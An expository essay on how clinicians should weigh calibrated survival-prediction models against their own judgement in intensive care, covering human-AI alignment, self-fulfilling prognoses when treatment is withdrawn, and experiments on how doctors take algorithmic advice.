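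Such private information changes the decision only if it moves the patient's probability across the treatment threshold. Here, the sign matters for thresholds between 3.75% and 35%. For a patient who valued survival as highly as the woman with pneumonia, whose threshold was 3%, treatment would be right with or without the sign. For a patient who shared the 17% threshold of the man who hated the ventilator, the sign would determine whether to treat. At a threshold of 5%, deferring to the model causes the opposite mistake, because the doctors would treat all 1,000 patients, including 800 for whom the burden outweighs the benefit.

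### Broken legs

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group rates to individuals. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. His objection has force when a doctor knows something more about the patient, such as a bedside sign. But a doctor who knows nothing more has no better estimate than the group's rate, and the fact that every patient is unique gives her no reason to raise it rather than lower it.

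Paul Meehl, a psychologist known for comparing clinicians with formulas, gave an example of a justified exception to following a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts with 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg. It is rational to drop the prediction, even though the formula is sound, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to include them.

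Meehl also warned that people see broken legs too often. In the bedside example, suppose the doctor correctly spots all 200 patients with the sign but also imagines it in some of the other 800, and treats them too. Each of those patients has a 3.75% chance, so treating one loses 0.9625 − 0.0375 × 4 = 0.81 on the same scale. About 185 such mistakes cancel the gain of 150, and the doctor then does no better than one who always follows the model.

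A broken leg is an unusually good exception because anyone can confirm it and can tell without statistics how it will affect plans for an evening out. A doctor's feeling that a patient "looks like a fighter" has neither advantage. The bedside sign example also assumed that the doctor knew the 35% figure, which in practice would require records of what happened to patients with the sign.

Formulas have usually been at least as accurate as clinicians. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl cited a review of 136 studies from many fields, no more than 5% of which found the clinician more accurate. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before trusting a clinician over a formula, but it isn't decisive for intensive care, where Boeck and colleagues found that nurses and doctors ranked ventilated patients better than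 statistical models did. Comparing clinicians with formulas also doesn't show how well a clinician would do with the formula's help.

### When combining the two estimates fails

A doctor can do better by combining the model's estimate with the bedside sign than by relying on either alone. But Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this does not always work, even when the model is calibrated.

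They consider a doctor who forms her own level of confidence that treatment will succeed, then sees the model's probability, then decides whether to treat. They assume that a rational doctor follows a monotone rule, meaning that a rise in either her confidence or the model's probability never makes her less willing to treat. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the model is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's confidence rises with the true chance of success, yet every monotone rule is worse than the best possible rule.

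The proof includes a small construction with six equally common combinations of confidence. The table illustrates it with invented numbers for 600 patients, 100 for each combination. Each cell gives the share who would survive if treated.

| Doctor's confidence | Model gives 30% | Model gives 40% | Model gives 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 10% | 70% | no patients |
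| High | 70% | 10% | 70% |

The model is calibrated. Of the 300 patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of survival, for instance, 90 survive. The doctor is sensible too, since survival rises from 10% to 40% to 50% as her confidence goes from low to high. But among the patients to whom the model gives 40%, the 100 about whom she has medium confidence have a 70% chance, and the 100 about whom she has high confidence have a 10% chance. With a treatment threshold of 20%, she ought to treat the first group and not the second. A monotone rule doesn't allow this, because if it treats patients at medium confidence, it must also treat those with the same model probability at high confidence. She must therefore either treat both groups or withhold treatment from the first.

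Calling such a doctor "rational" is a little generous, because a fully rational doctor who had the whole table would follow it, however odd it looked. The theorem better describes a limit on people who don't have the table and reasonably assume that two encouraging opinions are better than one. It also proves only that such cases exist, not how common they are in hospitals.

The remedy is a condition that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call human-alignment. Let h be the doctor's confidence and b the model's. The two are perfectly aligned if, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

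P(survives | h, b) ≤ P(survives | h′, b′)

So when both are at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, the first group must do at least as well. The bedside example meets this condition, which is why combining worked there. The table violates it by 60 percentage points. If no violation exceeds α, some monotone rule comes within α(B + 1.5H) of the best possible result per patient, where B and H are the benefit and burden in the threshold formula.

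A hospital could achieve alignment by calibrating the model separately at each level of the doctor's confidence, a procedure called multicalibration. The doctor would record her confidence first, and the software would then adjust its probability. In the table, a patient given 30% would instead get 70% if the doctor's confidence was high and 10% otherwise. The hospital would need outcome data for every level of confidence, and the adjusted probability would no longer be independent of the doctor's judgment.

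Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also looked at 15,063 predictions that 471 people had made with an AI's help in an earlier study, across four tasks that included dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. People did better on all four tasks with the AI's help than alone, but they beat the AI only at recognising American cities from photographs, the best-aligned task. With only four tasks, which also differ in many other ways, we can't tell whether alignment was the reason.

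### The card game

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea directly in an online card game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, the computer picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 cards from the pile, stated how confident they were that the picked card was red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's probability and could revise both answers. A correct final guess won a point, worth 12p, and a wrong one lost a point.

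Of the 703 people, 302 played only to supply data for recalibrating the AI. The others formed four groups of about 100. Three of these groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, and the researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards the players tended to see. Alignment was worst in the group whose visible cards they skewed towards the AI's probability, where the largest violation was 20 percentage points. The largest violation was 10 points in the group whose cards they skewed away from the AI's probability and 6 points in the group with no skew.

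The researchers counted how often the final guess matched the more common colour in the pile. Players whose first guess was wrong ended with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group.

The way the researchers created the misalignment probably explains part of this gap. When most of a pile was red but the AI gave red less than 50%, the skew in the worst-aligned group hid red cards from the player. The player was then likely to make the same mistake as the AI and so could not learn from it.

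The fourth group provides a cleaner comparison because its players saw cards with the same skew as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI for each level of player confidence. The largest violation fell from 20 points to 12, and correct final guesses became only about 2 points more common. The evidence for that gain was strong among players who had started with the right colour and weak among those who had started with the wrong one. Alignment may well matter a great deal, but the available method of producing it has so far led to only a small improvement.

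### Learning, merging and delegating

In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (May 2026), Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez studied how quickly someone could learn when to follow an AI. Suppose a doctor has four levels of confidence and the model's estimates fall into ten bands. Without alignment, she may have to learn from experience what to do in each of 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs only four cut-offs, one for each level of her confidence, and treats whenever the model's estimate is above the cut-off for her level. The researchers tested learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Even though alignment was imperfect, the algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that learned each combination separately, except on the worst-aligned task, guessing incomes from census data.

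Their proof assumes that the decision-maker always finds out what the right decision would have been. A card player does, because the computer reveals the card whatever the player guesses. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that a doctor may not, since nobody can observe whether a treatment would have helped a patient who never received it. If an intensive care doctor wrongly withdraws ventilation, the patient dies as the doctor expected, so the doctor doesn't find out that the decision was wrong.

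In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (June 2026), Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues studied systems that merge a human's prediction with a model's, or choose which of the two to use. They proved that common ways of merging lose some of what the human knows. If a doctor enters only "will survive" or "will die", the software gets the same input whether her verdict is confident or marginal, so the merged probability is not calibrated for the distinctions she draws.

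Merging can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose that half of all patients survive, and that the doctor and the model each give one patient a 20% chance of survival. If they used separate evidence, the two estimates reinforce each other and the combined chance is about 6%. If both relied on the same blood test, it is still 20%. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a standard merging method that assumes separate evidence. When people and a model had classified the same photographs, the best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best merged predictions. The best-calibrated version did give the best merged predictions for skin lesions, where the model used only images and a simulated human used only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. A doctor's disagreement with the model is therefore much weaker evidence if she has only reread the laboratory results that the model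 already used than if she has seen the patient grip a hand.

Delegation avoids merging, but it requires a way to choose which cases go to the human. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that software generally can't make this choice optimally when the human relies on information the software lacks. For example, a doctor might predict better than the model for patients who are awake and worse for those who are sedated. If the records don't include sedation, the software can't send her only the patients who are awake, so at best it can send her the groups in which she does better on average.

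### When equally accurate models disagree

The discussion so far has covered deference to a single model. But a hospital could often have bought another, equally accurate model that might give the same patient a different probability. This can happen even when both models are perfectly calibrated, because each gives the rate of the outcome in a different reference class.

In the following invented example, one model uses only kidney function and the other uses only frailty. There are 100 patients in each row.

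| Kidneys | Frailty | Kidney model | Frailty model | Survive if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Fit | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Working | Frail | 30% | 8% | 10% |
| Failing | Fit | 8% | 30% | 10% |
| Failing | Frail | 8% | 8% | 6% |

Both models are calibrated, and their AUCs and Brier scores are identical. Yet for half of the patients, one model gives a probability of 30% and the other gives 8%. Real models share most of their inputs, so they may differ less than this, but models with similar accuracy can still give the same patient different probabilities.

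A doctor who has seen neither output is better off trusting either model than the overall survival rate of 19%. Once she has seen both, she can't adopt both 30% and 8%, and the models' track records give her no reason to prefer one. Her reason for believing the 8%, that it came from a calibrated and accurate model, also applies to the 30%.

Averaging the two models' probabilities can lead to a bad decision. The average here is 19%, but the patients concerned have a 10% chance. For someone with a threshold of 17%, averaging would lead to treatment that isn't worthwhile. Agreement between the models can also be misleading, since patients to whom both give 30% have a 50% chance. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof that no fixed rule for combining calibrated predictions is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worse predictor, apart from trivial rules such as always following the same one.

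The doctor needs to know what happened to earlier patients who received the same pair of estimates. With those records she could adopt 10%, a figure neither model gave. Without them, she can at least check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Someone with the woman's threshold of 3% should have treatment whichever model is right. For someone with a threshold of 17%, the two models support opposite decisions, so if a hospital runs only one of them, whether treatment continues depends on which one it chose.

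## How a survival estimate can cause the outcome it predicts

The examples in the last section were about how many patients survive if doctors treat them. Hospital records show how many survived after whatever doctors did, which often included stopping treatment. A model fitted to those records therefore reflects the effects of past decisions as well as disease. If its estimates lead doctors to stop treatment more often, more patients die, and their deaths enter the records used to fit the next model. A prediction that causes its own outcome through the decisions it prompts is called a self-fulfilling prophecy.

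### How the loop works

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same severe illness. With continued treatment, 20% of such patients survive, and none survive if doctors withdraw it. Doctors withdrew treatment from half of the 1,000 for reasons unrelated to their chances of survival, such as which consultant was on duty. Of the 500 who stayed on treatment, 100 survived. A model whose only input is the illness gives every new patient a 10% chance of survival, which is perfectly calibrated because 100 of the 1,000 survived.

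The hospital then decides to treat only patients with at least a 15% chance of survival. The real chance with treatment is 20%, so doctors should treat everyone, but they treat nobody because the model's estimate is 10%.

| Policy for 1,000 patients | Treated | Survivors | Estimate from these records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 500 | 100 | 10% |
| Following the model with a 15% threshold | 0 | 0 | 0% |
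| Treating everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

A team that audits the model a year later will find that it predicted 10% survival and that nobody survived. They will probably conclude that it was too optimistic, although the true chance of survival was 20%. After retraining on the new records, the model will predict 0%, and every later outcome will match that prediction.

The result depends on the share of patients, w, from whom doctors withdrew treatment before the model was introduced. The model's estimate is 20% × (1 − w), which falls below 15% once w is more than a quarter. A hospital that had withdrawn treatment from only a fifth of patients would get an estimate of 16%, so it would treat everyone, and its next model would give the correct 20%. Two hospitals with identical patients, treatments and thresholds could therefore end up with survival rates of 20% and zero.

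Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025). A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs or of the heart and lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. He doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do others like him. When the hospital retrains the model on records from 2020 to 2025, the estimate for such patients falls to 0%.

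ECMO might improve during those years, but the hospital wouldn't learn whether it now saves transplant patients, because none would receive it. Balcarcel and colleagues also object to using the risk of death to judge whether treatment will help. ECMO may be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, yet worthwhile for a stem-cell patient whose risk of death is also high.

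### Harmful models that pass their checks

Hospitals usually monitor a model by checking whether it still predicts well. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

In one example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example slow-growing ones don't respond at all, so the centre has stopped treating the only patients who benefited.

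The following numbers are invented, with 500 patients in each group.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 100 fewer people survive to six months. The policy also widens the gap between the two groups, which makes the model better at distinguishing survivors from non-survivors.

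The proof assumes that the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital reserves treatment for the group with better predicted survival, and treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group, the AUC cannot fall, no matter how well the model ranked patients beforehand. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases with ordinary treatment effects, and in some the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They left past policies that treated only some patients for later work, so their theorems don't cover the hospital that had withdrawn treatment from half its patients, but the arithmetic in that example doesn't depend on them.

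A model's AUC can fall when doctors use it to improve survival. Suppose the cancer centre had given radiotherapy to nobody, then used the model to find and treat patients with fast-growing tumours. Survival in that group would rise from 20% to 40%, and the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. A manager who judged both policies by AUC would cancel this one, even though it saved 100 lives, and keep the policy that led to 100 more deaths. To interpret a change in AUC, the manager needs to know which patients the centre treated before and after it adopted the model.

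Calibration would have revealed a problem at the cancer centre, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But good calibration after deployment isn't evidence of benefit either. For each group of patients,

change in survival = change in the share treated × effect of treatment on survival

If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every group, either doctors treat patients as they did before or the change in treatment doesn't affect survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

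That conclusion is too strong when the treatment is itself a burden. If the cancer centre had stopped radiotherapy only for slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 500 people would have avoided the side effects. Sparing dying patients a burden is one of the main reasons to use survival estimates in intensive care. The theorem still rules out citing a model's unchanged calibration as proof that it has saved lives.

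### Successful warnings that look like false alarms

A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, if it prompts doctors to treat a patient instead of stopping treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns when a ward patient with sepsis is likely to have a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which may prevent the drop.

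Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 60% risk, and 60 of them would deteriorate without early treatment. If treatment prevents 40 of those cases, only 20 patients deteriorate, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk threefold. Staff may stop trusting it. If the hospital retrains it on these outcomes, its estimate for such patients falls to 20%, which may be too low to trigger a warning. Without the warning, doctors no longer give early treatment, and 60 in 100 deteriorate again. The hospital can at least see that mistake in its records, but they don't show which patients who died without a ventilator would have survived on one.

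A successful warning system is hard to distinguish from one that has really become less accurate. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* sets out four situations of increasing difficulty. In the simplest, the hospital introduces a new treatment alongside the model and gives the treatment only to some of the patients the model flags. In the hardest, doctors were already using the treatment, and new standards of care or other AI tools also change who receives it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how consistently staff act on the warnings. If staff nearly always act on them, an apparent loss of accuracy may mean that the treatment is working.

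### Coma after cardiac arrest

Doctors have worried for years about self-fulfilling prophecies in the care of people who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest, which deprives the brain of oxygen. Doctors use tests of reflexes, brain activity and blood to predict whether these patients will recover. If doctors predict a poor recovery, the team and family often withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and the patient dies.

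Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, note that such a death looks the same whether the prediction was right or wrong. They call a prophecy "transformative" if the patient would otherwise have had a good outcome, and "operative" if the outcome would have been poor anyway. Because nobody can tell which happened, even correct predictions provide no evidence that the test works. Mistaken optimism is easier to see, because the patient stays on treatment and either doesn't recover or survives in a state the family finds unbearable. Mertens and colleagues argue that doctors who see only this kind of mistake may become steadily more pessimistic.

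An established test's hidden errors can distort how new tests are evaluated and trained. One such test measures the brain's response to electrical stimulation of a nerve, and Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate that it wrongly indicates a poor outcome in 7.7% of patients who would do well. If doctors withdraw treatment whenever this test is abnormal, 77 of every 1,000 patients who would have recovered will die. If researchers then evaluate a better test that correctly predicts recovery for those 77, they will count all 77 predictions as wrong. A machine-learning model trained on the same records will learn to reproduce the old test's errors. Doctors' knowledge of a new test's results can also influence the outcomes used to judge it, and in one review only 9 of 73 studies reported keeping the results from the treating doctors.

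In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 specialists to review the deaths of 1,431 patients from a registry in Pittsburgh. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of these patients because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after doctors had limited some treatments. For each case, three or four specialists independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

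| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one specialist gave this | All specialists gave this |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% of cases | 16% of cases |
| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

The median estimate was below 1%, so the study gives little reason to think that most of these patients would have woken. But it shows that specialists often disagree about whether a patient had any real chance. Nobody can check their answers against what would have happened. The specialists also knew that the patients had died, and had gained their experience in a field where withdrawing treatment hides mistaken predictions. The registry data alone can't settle the matter, because the share of good outcomes is 26% if every uncertain case counts as poor and 86% if every one counts as good.

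Better evidence comes from patients whose treatment continued. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, studied 130 patients at a hospital in South Korea, where the law tightly restricts withdrawal of treatment. Eye reflexes were absent in six of the 62 patients who later did well. A doctor elsewhere who relied on that sign might have let those six die. But no patient who did well had poor results on all the tests in any combination studied.

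Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest. They excluded patients whose doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment in the first four weeks. A third of the patients had a good outcome a year later. Of the 29 patients who were tested in the first week and later recovered, five had absent eye reflexes, which wrongly pointed to a poor outcome. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had at least two unfavourable results, and none of them recovered well.

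Zero out of 16 is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 20%, so this result would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with larger studies from South Korea and Italy. Goetze and colleagues also found that the excluded patients had test results as bad as, or worse than, those of patients who did poorly despite continued treatment. This suggests that doctors at these hospitals were mostly not withdrawing treatment from people who would have recovered. Prognosis after cardiac arrest is therefore still useful despite the risk of self-fulfilling prophecies. Doctors can be fairly confident when several tests agree after repeated assessment, but fewer than a quarter of the patients with poor outcomes met that standard. For the rest, an early decision to withdraw treatment could still hide a mistaken prognosis. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac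 Arrest Survivors* reports that about three-quarters of those who woke late had good neurological function six months later.

### Ways to break the loop

**Trials of deployment.** A hospital system can randomly give some units or clinicians access to a model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the others. Both van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues regard such cluster-randomised trials as the best test of whether using a model helps. These trials avoid a weakness of before-and-after comparisons, in which other changes at the hospital can affect survival. But they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They also compare the model only with current practice. In the worked example, a trial would show that 10% of patients survive without the model and none survive with it, but not that 20% would survive if everyone were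 treated.

A model can instead estimate a patient's chance of survival if treatment continues and, separately, if it stops. Researchers call this "prediction under intervention". In the worked example, the estimates would be 20% if treatment continues and 0% if it stops.

Data that support the estimate are hard to find. Randomised trials are the best source, but doctors can't ethically withdraw life support at random. Researchers who use ordinary records must adjust for the reasons some patients stayed on treatment and others didn't. One method gives extra weight to patients who stayed on treatment but resemble those whose treatment doctors usually withdrew. It works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

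Suppose that the doctors in the worked example had used unrecorded bedside signs to identify the sicker half and withdrawn treatment from them, and that only 4% of that half would have survived with treatment. The true average for all 1,000 patients would then be 12%, which is below the 15% threshold. A model that assumed every patient had the treated half's 20% chance of survival would recommend too much treatment. Doctors are worth consulting because they have such private information, but it also makes the records of their decisions harder to learn from. Once a hospital withdraws treatment from every patient of a certain kind, it has no treated patients of that kind from whom to estimate survival with treatment.

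Data from countries where treatment continues, such as South Korea, can reveal recoveries that withdrawing treatment would have prevented. But doctors there may still treat a patient less intensively if they expect a poor outcome, as Elmer and colleagues note. Differences in resources and resuscitation can also make survival rates hard to apply elsewhere. These data are probably more useful for checking whether a test ever wrongly predicts a poor outcome than for setting an exact survival estimate in another country.

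Prince and colleagues suggest that a model should give an outcome less weight if an earlier decision influenced it. In the worked example, counting each withdrawn patient as half a patient raises the estimate from 10% to 13%, which is still below the threshold. The weight would have to be under a third for treatment to continue. A weight of zero gives the correct 20%, but only because withdrawal in that example was unrelated to the patients' chances of survival. If doctors withdrew treatment from the sickest patients, leaving those patients out would make the estimate too high. Down-weighting also leaves less data for training, and it requires the hospital to have recorded which deaths followed a decision to stop treatment. Prince and colleagues also propose looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, though those patients may have had unrecorded strengths.

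None of these methods corrects the problem automatically. For a model already in use, the most practical first step is to record who had treatment withdrawn, when and why, because without this record nobody can tell how much the loop has affected outcomes.

### What a calibrated model has earned

The last section based its case for deference on a model's record, but because of the loop, we also need to ask what that record measured. In the worked example, 10% is an excellent estimate of how many patients will survive if the hospital goes on withdrawing treatment from half of them. A doctor deciding whether to continue treatment needs to know the chance of survival with it. If she knows how the hospital treated its past patients, she should put that chance at 20%, even though she has noticed nothing special about this patient.

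The same reasoning applies to the woman with pneumonia, whose estimated chance of survival is 8%. If the model learned from similar patients who all stayed on treatment, 8% is the right figure to use. If doctors withdrew treatment from half of them regardless of their prospects, and all of those patients died, her chance with treatment is 16%. Her own threshold is about 3%, so treatment should continue in either case. The man who hated the ventilator has a threshold of 17%. If doctors withdrew treatment in the same way from more than about 53% of similar patients, his chance with treatment is above that threshold and the decision changes. A doctor who sees only the 8% can't know how often treatment was withdrawn.

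This is a reason to question the model's estimate, but not a reason for doctors to trust their own judgement instead. Elmer and colleagues point out that clinicians also learn from deaths that follow withdrawal of treatment, which could help explain why staff in Boeck and colleagues' study were too pessimistic. A doctor who has always withdrawn treatment from a certain kind of patient has never seen one survive, so her certainty is no better founded than the retrained model's estimate of 0%.

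## How clinicians and others weigh the estimate against their own judgement

A doctor who has her own estimate can ignore the model's, adopt it, or settle somewhere between the two. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people use advice, and researchers have recently run similar experiments with doctors and algorithms. Most of these measure how far people move towards a machine's estimate, but fewer test whether they were right to do so.

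### The weight of advice

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant reads a case and gives an estimate. The researchers then show a second estimate, say where it came from, and ask for a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 60% chance of surviving the next two weeks, is advised that the chance is 90%, and changes her estimate to 72%. She has moved 12 of the 30 points towards the advice, so the weight she gave it is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

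The right weight for the advisor's estimate depends on how accurate the doctor and the advisor are. If they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, she should average the two estimates, which gives the advisor's a weight of 0.5. If her typical error is d and the advisor's is m, the best weight is d² / (d² + m²), so a model whose typical error is half of hers should get a weight of 0.8. This formula suits quantities such as months of survival. It is only a rough guide for probabilities, because two people with separate evidence for a 20% chance can justifiably settle on 6%, as in the earlier example.

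People usually give advice too little weight. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports that in earlier experiments, the weight people gave another person's advice rarely approached 0.5. In the first study to use the measure, it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. But the participants were typically students, and many of the questions tested general knowledge.

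### The same advice from an algorithm or a colleague

The closest test with survival estimates so far is *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 283 doctors, nurses and other palliative care staff, nearly all in Britain. Each participant read five summaries based on real patients with advanced cancer and estimated each patient's chance of living another two weeks. Everyone then saw the same advice, which came from an algorithm called PiPS-B14. The researchers told half the participants that the advice came from an algorithm. They told the other half that it came from a colleague, described as a nurse to doctors and as a doctor to everyone else.

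Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.31 when they thought it came from a colleague. Doctors gave less weight than nurses to both sources, but the gap between algorithm and colleague was the same in both professions. Years of experience had no detectable effect on this gap.

For a clinician who starts at 60% and sees advice of 90%, these weights lead to final estimates of 73% and 69%. The four-point gap changes the decision only if the patient's treatment threshold lies between the two estimates, and Bruun and colleagues say its clinical importance is unclear. The researchers had also told the algorithm group that the tool was as accurate as a doctor's or nurse's prediction. This may have reassured participants in a way that the description "another clinician" did not, although it gave them no reason to prefer the tool to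 a colleague.

Pálfi and colleagues asked 157 British GPs to estimate the chance that each of 20 invented patients had bowel cancer, then showed them the figure from an established risk calculator. On average, the GPs gave the calculator's figure a weight of 0.54, slightly more than they gave their own estimate, which suggests that they trusted the calculator about as much as their own judgement.

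Few individual answers were close to that average. GPs kept their original estimate in 29% of responses and adopted the calculator's figure exactly in 27%. Only 12% of responses ended near the middle.

Because of this spread, two doctors who start with the same estimate and see the same model estimate could make opposite decisions about the man who hated the ventilator, whose treatment threshold is 17%. Suppose both doctors put his chance at 30% and the model gives 8%. A doctor who gave the model's estimate the average weight would end at 18% and continue treatment. But in 38% of the GPs' responses the weight was above 0.8, which here would mean an estimate below 13% and a decision to stop.

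The GPs also changed their estimates more when the calculator disagreed with them more, although the increase slowed when the disagreement was large. This conflicts with an interview study cited by Pálfi and colleagues, in which experienced GPs claimed to ignore the calculator when it contradicted their judgement.

### Better prognoses and unchanged recommendations

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, asked 51 American oncologists about three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated each patient's life expectancy and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and whether they would discuss wishes for future care. They then saw a forecast from a fictional algorithm and answered again. The share of accurate life expectancy estimates rose from 54.9%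 to 75.8%.

The study's design made a gain of this kind almost inevitable. The researchers took each patient's "correct" life expectancy from a published index, which they had adjusted after consulting five lung cancer specialists. They centred the algorithm's forecast on that figure and counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of it. For one patient, the correct answer was 21 months, the algorithm forecast 18 to 24 months, and anything from 14 to 28 months counted as accurate. An oncologist who picked any number in the algorithm's range was therefore certain to be scored as accurate. Measured accuracy would have risen just as much if the index had been badly wrong about how long such patients live.

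The 20.9 points therefore measure how many oncologists followed the advice. Results for different ways of presenting the forecast support this reading. Accuracy rose by 27 points when the algorithm gave only a range of months. When it showed only how the patient compared with the oncologist's other patients, the oncologists had no number to copy, and accuracy changed by 2 points, which could easily be chance.

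The oncologists hardly changed their recommendations after seeing the forecast, altering 1.3% of their answers about discussing future care and 0.7% of those about palliative care. For the patient with the worst prognosis, at least 94% had already recommended each step, so there was little room for an increase. Only 43% would have referred the patient with the best prognosis to palliative care. But the algorithm predicted that she would live 30 to 40 months, so it gave oncologists who refer patients only when death is near no reason to refer her earlier.

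Parikh and colleagues suggest that the forecasts may not have moved the oncologists' estimates across the thresholds those oncologists use, and that some may have stuck to a recommendation they had just made. In either case, the oncologists could still have believed the forecast.

### Unsafe advice in intensive care

Several experiments have tested intensive care doctors on sepsis, where the best doses of fluid and of drugs to raise blood pressure are often uncertain. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 doctors to choose doses for patients described on a computer. Seeing an AI's suggestion shifted their prescriptions significantly, while seeing what other doctors had prescribed did not. This comparison is weaker than the one with palliative clinicians, because the AI and the other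 doctors had chosen different doses. Explaining the AI's suggestion did not increase its influence.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice. They put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and saw an invented AI recommendation for each one. Four of the recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose pressure was already high.

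The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they would have either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior opinion. When the nurse urged them to let an unsafe recommendation go ahead, only two of the 38 doctors gave in, both junior.

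These doctors were good at spotting extreme doses, but a wrong survival estimate may be harder to catch. If the model estimates an 8% chance of survival for a patient whose real chance is 28%, the number itself doesn't look dangerous.

A doctor can also refuse to let the AI act and still prescribe a dose closer to the one it suggested. How far doctors moved towards the AI's recommendation, known as the weight of advice, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Average doses of the blood pressure drug shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. But the doctors who moved most towards unsafe doses tended to ask for senior help.

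Explanations probably did little to help these doctors recognise bad advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 doctors looked during the simulation (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*). The doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not clearly look at the explanations more often. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

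Experts can also err by ignoring good advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists switched answers only 10% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. By contrast, Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 GPs correctly disagreed with an AI's wrong advice about a skin problem. Specialist knowledge is a likely reason for the difference, though the two studies used different tasks.

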